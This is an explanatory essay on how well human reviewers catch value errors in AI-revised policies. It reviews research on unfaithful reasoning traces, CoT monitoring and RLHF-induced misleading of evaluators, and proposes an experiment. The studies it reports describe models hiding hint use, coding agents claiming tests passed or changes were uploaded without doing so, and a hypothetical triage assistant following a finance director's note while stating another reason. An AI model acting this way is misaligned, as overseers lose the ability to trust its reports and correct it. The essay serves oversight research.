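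In the first two experiments, with 247 and 487 people, d′ was 1.66 and 1.78. The first figure corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. Correct answers in the first experiment took about five seconds on average. People did fairly well without seeing how the company reached its decisions, though the tasks differ too much to compare these d′ values directly with those for moral reasoning.

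However, this result is mostly due to the rule. Once people know that the average must exceed 3.5, they can find an unjust decision largely by arithmetic. A value error becomes much like a factual one when the people responsible have stated their standard precisely and the reviewer has learned it.

Even with a precise rule, people suspected discrimination more readily when someone had been refused a raise than when someone had received one. In the first experiment, this difference implies that they flagged about 83% of unjust refusals and 66% of unjust raises, but also that they mistakenly flagged fair refusals more often than fair raises. The effect was about half as large when the researchers repeated the experiment. People were also somewhat more likely to flag a decision that fit the stereotype of a woman losing out or a man benefiting.

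This is another reason to try the new triage rule on sample patients. People can see whom the rule harms when a waiting list puts an uninsured stroke patient near the bottom, but they can't see it from the phrase "care completion score".

Reviewers who see only the final output can miss a value error when a bad reason happens to produce an acceptable result. After revision 4, the triage score still includes urgency, and it uses insurance approval only to estimate the chance that a patient completes treatment. On a day when every patient has similar insurance, the waiting list may look sensible. A reviewer who reads the revision can see that insurance now affects who gets a bed and object before an uninsured patient arrives.

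Accuracy scores can hide this benefit. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, a reviewer who rejected a correct recommendation because the AI had relied on gendered words made a mistake, since the person in the biography was a teacher. But an employer that forbids the use of gender in hiring might still welcome the objection, because the reviewer correctly noticed that the AI had used gender.

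## Whether the visible steps show what produced the output

An employer can object to an AI's use of gender only if something on the screen reveals it. Likewise, the hospital's reviewer can object only to influences that the display reveals. Suppose the assistant, while looking for data, opens a note in which the finance director asks for more high-priced treatments. It then makes revision 5 and gives the usual explanation, that every treatment has a price. Without the note, it would have measured benefit by years of life gained.

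Faithfulness is how closely a displayed reasoning trace or report reflects what produced the output. The trace in this example is unfaithful. The reviewer can still see the word "price" in the policy, but can't tell where it came from or which other revisions the note may have influenced.

The records that a reviewer might see differ in who or what makes them:

| Record | Made by | What it shows about revision 5 | What it can leave out |
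|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Software that compares two versions | "Expected benefit" became "price" | The reason for the change |
| Action log | Software that runs the assistant | The assistant opened the director's note and the billing database | What the assistant took from them |
| Reasoning trace | The model | "Every treatment has a price" | Any influence the model doesn't mention |
| Final report | The model | "Made benefit measurable" | Most of the work |

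A diff shows exactly what changed, and a log shows exactly what the assistant did, but neither shows why. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents, which write their own plans and final reports but not their logs. Reviewers may not get a full reasoning trace either. Of the 5,851 coding sessions in the study, only 11.5% contained any separate reasoning, and half of those passages were no longer than 40 characters, which suggests that they were summaries.

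### Testing reasoning with planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

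The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The hospital could run a similar test by giving the assistant the same files with and without the director's note.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge in their visible reasoning that they used a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that acknowledged it. When further training made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

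Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not reliably higher for larger models.

This doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, probably because the new hints were blunter and the test for acknowledging them was looser, though the model may also have changed.

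The scoring method makes a large difference too. Young used two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase, and three other AI models judged the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, first method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
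| A professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor case is the closest match to the finance director case, because in both the model follows what someone important seems to want. Models often failed to acknowledge this kind of pressure when measured by the first method, but almost always acknowledged it when measured by the second. Both results could be right if many traces mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. In the finance director case, a reviewer who read such a trace would at least learn that the director's note exists.

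Reviewers who see only the answer would learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. But their task was only to select an answer, so they may have had no reason to mention the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option, and the model might then choose its answer for the reasons in the trace. This argument supports treating the trace as an account of the reasoning, but it doesn't much help the hospital's reviewer, who would want to know about the director's note either way.

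A trace with nothing suspicious in it is therefore only weak reassurance. Suppose that 20 of 100 policies reflect an improper influence, and that the influence appears in the traces for 70% of those 20. Then 6 of the 86 policies with clean traces, or 7%, are influenced. If it appears in only 25%, then 15 of the 95 policies with clean traces are influenced, or 16%, which is not much lower than the 20% among all the policies. A trace that refers to the director's note is worth following up at either rate.

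### What agents leave out of their reports

People who delegate a long task often read only the agent's final report. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a complete report would be as long as the log. A sparse report is also a weak warning sign, since the share of actions omitted was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

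Claims with no support in the log are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no command that would do so.

It is unclear how common this is. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, but they had chosen claims that simple matching could not settle. An AI judge accepted 66 of the same 99 claims, and most of its disagreements with the human reader favored the agent. A hospital that uses a second model to compare the assistant's report with its log could therefore get too favorable a result.

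Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. If the log contains every planned step in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. But where agents had departed furthest from their plans, the reports generally did match the plan better than the log. The triage assistant's plan was to tidy the policy, so a report that it had done so would fit the plan perfectly without mentioning urgency.

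In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader could learn from different records. They used a model to extract facts from the full records of 37 coding tasks and turn them into 4,799 questions. The model then answered the questions from each record, and incomplete answers received partial credit.

| Record | Average length in characters | Score |
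|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record with reasoning | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked the same questions, so they had the information but had not reported it. In one case, an agent found that some users who changed their password could get a server error when they returned on another device. Its reports never described this problem, although the researchers had asked it to assess the remaining risks.

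These scores measure what the records contain rather than what people would notice in them. Few people would read 167,000 characters to check a software fix. The small gain from adding the reasoning is also weak evidence about whether it helps people catch value errors, because only about 11% of the questions concerned decisions, assumptions or rejected options. Most were about facts, progress and failures, which a log records even without the reasoning.

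In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues took 286 omitted facts from 72 tasks and found that a reader could not infer 241 of them (84%) from the reports. Reading a report more carefully would therefore seldom have revealed the missing facts. Because the sample contained only omitted facts, the result doesn't show how much of what happened the reports leave out.

The researchers also gave some of these facts to an AI model acting as the agent's supervisor. The supervisor changed its next instruction about 72% of the time, compared with 53% when it received a fact it could already have known. But only one of the seven instructions they inspected explicitly addressed the new fact, so it is unclear whether the extra information improved the supervision.

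A report can also mention something in too little detail. Two people compared a sample of the unanswered questions with the reports and estimated that this problem accounted for 55% and 59% of the information lost. Adding another brief mention did not help. Adding evidence from the log raised the score by 19 points, although the researchers could see the answers when they chose it. For the triage policy, "Updated how the score measures benefit" would accurately describe revision 5, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

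### What training does to the visible steps

Process supervision rewards steps that look good to whoever judges them. If reviewers approve "every treatment has a price" more readily than "the finance director wants more revenue", training on their approval teaches the assistant to give the first reason, but not necessarily to stop following the director's note.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something like this happens with final answers and the arguments for them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs people are likely to approve. The researchers applied it to small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

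Training the models raised approval of their work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its correctness. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. People did not spend less time on the trained models' work.

After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them.

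These results no longer look like strong evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and encouraged models to exploit the reward. In the reading task, the training software cut off most of each story, so the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. When they corrected the problems in one version of the task, they found no evidence for the original claims, but they did not repeat the test with human judges.

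The original experiment still shows that people can find a model's mistakes harder to catch after training, but it is weak evidence that normal training has this effect. It may be more relevant to value errors than its critics' corrections suggest. Because of the bugs, neither the model nor the reward depended on the right answer, so training could only reward answers for sounding right. If the people rating the hospital's assistant don't know the board's priorities, their approval will also depend on what sounds right.

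Developers of reasoning models usually try not to reward or punish the chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace, itself, but they have sometimes done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI in which the systems that scored some models during training could see their CoT. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

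OpenAI found no clear sign that its mistake had made the traces less useful for spotting misbehavior. Redwood Research mostly agrees, but points out that OpenAI's tests could have missed a change in something that traces rarely mention. Redwood also warns that training on outputs alone can change the traces, so hiding them from the scoring system may not be enough to keep them informative. Models can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of their traces if training penalizes those thoughts.

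### What an incomplete record can still reveal

A record of a model's reasoning can expose a fault even if the record is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, agree that this has worked well for detecting misbehavior in current models, but warn that changes in training or larger models could make it less effective.

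This is good evidence that traces contain useful information, but the monitors are usually AI models, which can read every trace in full. A hospital reviewer who skims six revisions may miss what a monitor would find.

Value errors may also be easier to find in a trace than deliberate misbehavior. An assistant that considers price a reasonable measure of benefit has no reason to hide that it is using price, so it will probably say so in its trace. The reviewer can then object to the use of price without knowing about the director's note.

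Diffs and logs don't depend on the model's account of itself, but someone still has to recognize what matters in them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026) tested this by planting silent defects, which passed all existing tests but changed behavior that the software's documentation required. For example, a program that scores answers might accept an answer with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match.

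Eight AI models looked for 500 such defects using the code and documentation, which together contained all the necessary evidence. None scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Most did better when software first organized the evidence and linked related parts of the code. The study did not test people, so it is unclear whether the same help would work for human reviewers.

Comparing two records can reveal faults that neither shows alone. The claim that all tests pass looks fine in a report, and so does a log without a test command, but together they show that the agent had no basis for the claim. For the triage policy, software could list every file that the assistant opened but never mentioned in its reasoning. The finance director's note would be on that list, probably among many files that the assistant didn't need.

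## How a direct experiment could be designed

A direct test would show randomly assigned groups of people the same documents in different displays and count how many value errors each group catches. Researchers could start with 40 one-page policies, such as rules for hospital triage, school admissions or emergency housing. An AI assistant would produce two versions of each policy, making six revisions each time. One version would stay sound and the other would end up with a value error. Each reviewer would judge 20 policies, ten of them faulty, in one of four displays:

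1. the final output only
2. the final output with a cumulative diff from the original policy
3. all six revisions in order, each as a diff from the version before, followed by the final output
4. the same sequence with the assistant's stated reason for each revision

The experiment should introduce some errors abruptly and others gradually. For example, one revision could change "must" to "should aim to", or several revisions could soften it step by step. The final text has to be the same in both cases. Reviewers who see the final output or the cumulative diff then can't tell an abrupt error from a gradual one, so each of those displays needs only one group. The two displays of the sequence each need an abrupt group and a gradual group, which makes six groups in total instead of eight. If the threshold model is right, people who read the sequence will catch fewer gradual errors than abrupt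 ones.

Every planted error must be visible in the final text to someone who knows what the organization wants. If an error showed only in the revisions, the final-output group could not catch it.

The cumulative diff shows reviewers the original wording and marks the changes. To separate these two effects, an extra group could see the original and final versions side by side without marks. If that group did as well as the group with the diff, the benefit would come from having the original.

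### Fixing the standard

Before anyone plants an error, the person responsible for each policy should write down its priorities and which comes first when they conflict. At least three independent judges would then read every document without knowing which contain planted errors. They would say whether the person responsible would reject each document, and why. That person should also rule on the documents, since the judges can only predict the answer.

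One judge isn't enough to decide which documents contain value errors, because reviewers can disagree about what counts as a flaw. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had two medical reviewers check 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. The researchers labeled a sentence flawed if both objected and ambiguous if only one did. The value-error experiment could label documents the same way, leave the ambiguous ones out of the main analysis, and report how many there were.

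Documents meant to be sound need checking too. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, annotators read 648 AI-written arguments with the right verdict on whether a computer program worked, and found problems in 323 of them. If the policies labeled sound had similar unnoticed problems, reviewers who spotted them would be wrongly scored as raising false alarms.

None of these datasets covers value errors. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) came closer in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, for which they needed research proposals that ranged from ethical to unethical. They had 361 people rate proposals from 1 to 7 and kept the ones in each category whose ratings varied least. That gives a clear standard, but a hospital's board might not share the average opinion of strangers. Keeping only the cases on which judges agree also makes the errors more clear-cut than many real ones,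 so we would learn little about borderline cases.

### The reviewer's task and the clock

Reviewers would approve each document or return it with a reason, then rate their confidence. A return would count as a flag only if the reason is a conflict with the organization's priorities, so complaints about formatting would affect neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate. A stricter count would also require the reviewer to name the right conflict. At the end, the researchers should show reviewers the errors they didn't flag and ask whether they overlooked each one or saw and accepted it. Reviewers may not remember reliably, but their decisions alone can't show which happened.

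The experiment must also record how long people spend on each document. If they catch more errors with the full sequence but take twice as long, the extra time might explain the improvement. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that saved time means little unless one also counts the errors that get through. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst spends 34 minutes on an AI-written brief and corrects two wrong figures, while a careless analyst approves it in six minutes and looks more efficient if only time is measured.

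Lijo suggests reporting the cost of a missed error at which two ways of working break even. For two displays, ignoring false alarms, this is

break-even cost = extra minutes per document ÷ extra errors caught per document

Suppose showing the revisions adds four minutes per document and raises the share of value errors people catch from 40% to 55%. If one document in 20 has a value error, people catch 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 more errors per document, so each additional error caught takes 4 ÷ 0.0075 = 533 minutes of extra review. Showing the revisions is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than losing about nine hours of work. That seems likely for a triage policy and unlikely for a parking policy.

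Half of the reviewers should have no time limit, and the other half should have the same limit for every display, perhaps five minutes per document. The untimed reviews show what people do when they can skip the tedious parts, as the hospital's reviewer can, while the timed reviews show which display helps people catch more value errors in the same time. If a display has an advantage only in the untimed reviews, the advantage probably comes from longer reading.

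Measuring how long people take also helps to identify misplaced trust, which Lijo predicts will make work faster and worse. In a small test, an AI reviewer checked briefs that another model had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as the reviewer did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People might respond less drastically, but if a display made them both faster and less accurate, that would also suggest misplaced trust.

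### How many reviewers

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of value errors with one display and 55% with another. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

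Testing whether one effect depends on another takes more judgments than a simple comparison. For example, to find out whether the assistant's reasons do more harm when errors are gradual, researchers would need four groups of judgments, covering abrupt and gradual errors with and without reasons. They would compare two differences, and random variation in all four groups adds up. To detect an interaction of 15 percentage points, they would need about 340 judgments per group, or 1,360 in total, compared with 340 in total for the simple comparison.

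These figures hold only if every judgment is independent, but a careful reviewer will tend to do well on every document. If each reviewer judges ten faulty documents and the judgments correlate at 0.1, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 646 judgments, or 65 reviewers. Six groups need 390 reviewers, and running the experiment both with and without a time limit doubles that to 780. This would be a large study, but several of the experiments on AI explanations had about as many participants.

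The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, so a pilot study should measure it first. If it were 0.3, the multiplier would be 3.7 and each group would need about 126 reviewers. Ten sound documents per reviewer should be enough to study false alarms, since telling a rate of 10% from 20% takes about 196 independent judgments per group, or 38 reviewers after adjusting for a correlation of 0.1.

Giving each reviewer both abrupt and gradual errors would require fewer people. But Dissanayake and colleagues' results for silent defects suggest that someone who has just caught a blatant error may read the next document more carefully. This could hide the difference between the two kinds of error.

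Some of the silent defects in that study were far easier to catch than others, so with only three or four policies, the choice of policies could decide the result, however many people took part.

### What each position predicts

The table compares each display of the steps with the final output alone.

| | Steps expose faults | Steps mainly raise trust | Steps help if they are easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
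| Hit rate | Higher with the sequence | Lower with the sequence, lowest with reasons | Higher with the cumulative diff, little change with the sequence |
| False-alarm rate | No higher | Lower | No higher with the cumulative diff |
| Discrimination (d′) | Higher with the sequence | About the same | Higher mainly with the cumulative diff |
| Confidence in missed cases | No higher | Higher, highest with reasons | No firm prediction |
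| Effect of the time limit | Some advantage remains | Little change | The sequence does worse |

The experiment needs to measure the false-alarm rate to distinguish trust from overload. More trust should lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But if the sequence of revisions gives people too much to read, they may miss more errors while still wrongly flagging at least as many sound documents.

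If ease of checking is what matters, reviewers' confidence is hard to predict. People who know they skimmed a long sequence should not feel sure of their verdict. But in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a display designed to make checking easier left people more confident in their verdicts when they had missed errors. If the cumulative diff had the same effect, the hospital would have to weigh catching more errors against reviewers being less likely to ask for a second opinion.

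### Telling people what to look for

Reviewers who know the experiment is about value errors will look for them, and this may affect how many they catch much more than whether they see the revisions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code with two security faults. One fault put sensitive information in an error message, and the other used an outdated method to protect passwords.

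| | No special instructions | Told to focus on security |
|---|---|---|
| Error message fault found | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Password fault found | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A single instruction raised detection by 40 percentage points or more, compared with the 15 points assumed above for a display. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the two faults.

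The value-error experiment should therefore describe the task as an ordinary review, just as Braz and colleagues kept their real aim from participants. The organization's priorities could appear in a longer briefing that also covers style and legal requirements. A further group could receive an explicit warning, to test whether seeing the revisions still matters once people know what to look for. A one-sentence warning may help the hospital more than any diff would.

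Hiding the aim works only for a while, because reviewers will start to notice that half of the documents are faulty. The researchers should therefore report results for the first faulty document separately. But learning that errors are common doesn't affect everyone. Partway through the work on *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians were told that the model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while the others' agreement hardly changed.

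### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones AI systems make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, so a different mix could have produced quite different scores.

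Many of the planted value errors should be deletions, because diffs should help most with those. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that nothing in a finished document leads the reader to what is missing. But people don't always miss deletions more often than other errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues found that physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The experiment should report results for deletions and additions separately, because a combined average would depend on how many of each the researchers planted.

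Another option is to have an AI assistant edit many policies in the ordinary way and use the value errors that judges find in the results. The assistant's reasons would be genuine, whereas researchers who plant an error also have to make up a reason for it. But this method would leave out the subtlest errors, because it can include only those the judges find.

### When errors are rare

Half of the documents in the proposed experiment are faulty, but in a hospital one in 50 might be. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

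The main reason is that people become less ready to flag anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for flagging was much higher (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations), while d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

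This suggests that d′ from the experiment would carry over to the hospital better than the hit rate would. A reviewer with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of about 1.4. If the reviewer's threshold rises by half a standard deviation, the hit rate falls to 35% and the false-alarm rate to 4%, but d′ stays the same.

Judgments about ethics may shift in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching.

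Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots were blue as blue dots became rare. People told after each answer whether it was right called fewer ambiguous dots blue, and those without feedback called more of them blue. The hospital's reviewer seldom learns whether an approval was a mistake, so the experiment should also give no feedback during the review. It is less clear that reviewers would then become stricter, because Caruso and colleagues describe several realistic search tasks in which withholding feedback removed the usual shift without reversing it.

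The practice round could affect the results. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people look for cancerous cells in images, a fifth of which showed one. Some images came with feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Practice documents should therefore contain errors about as often as the real ones do.

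Researchers also cannot assume that several reviewers would make up for one another's misses. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same cells.

A second experiment could compare the final output with the best of the other displays, using one faulty document in 20. Each reviewer would see only one value error, so there would be no correlated judgments to adjust for, but 170 judgments per display would take 170 reviewers. Together, the two groups would read 6,800 documents to produce 340 chances to catch an error.
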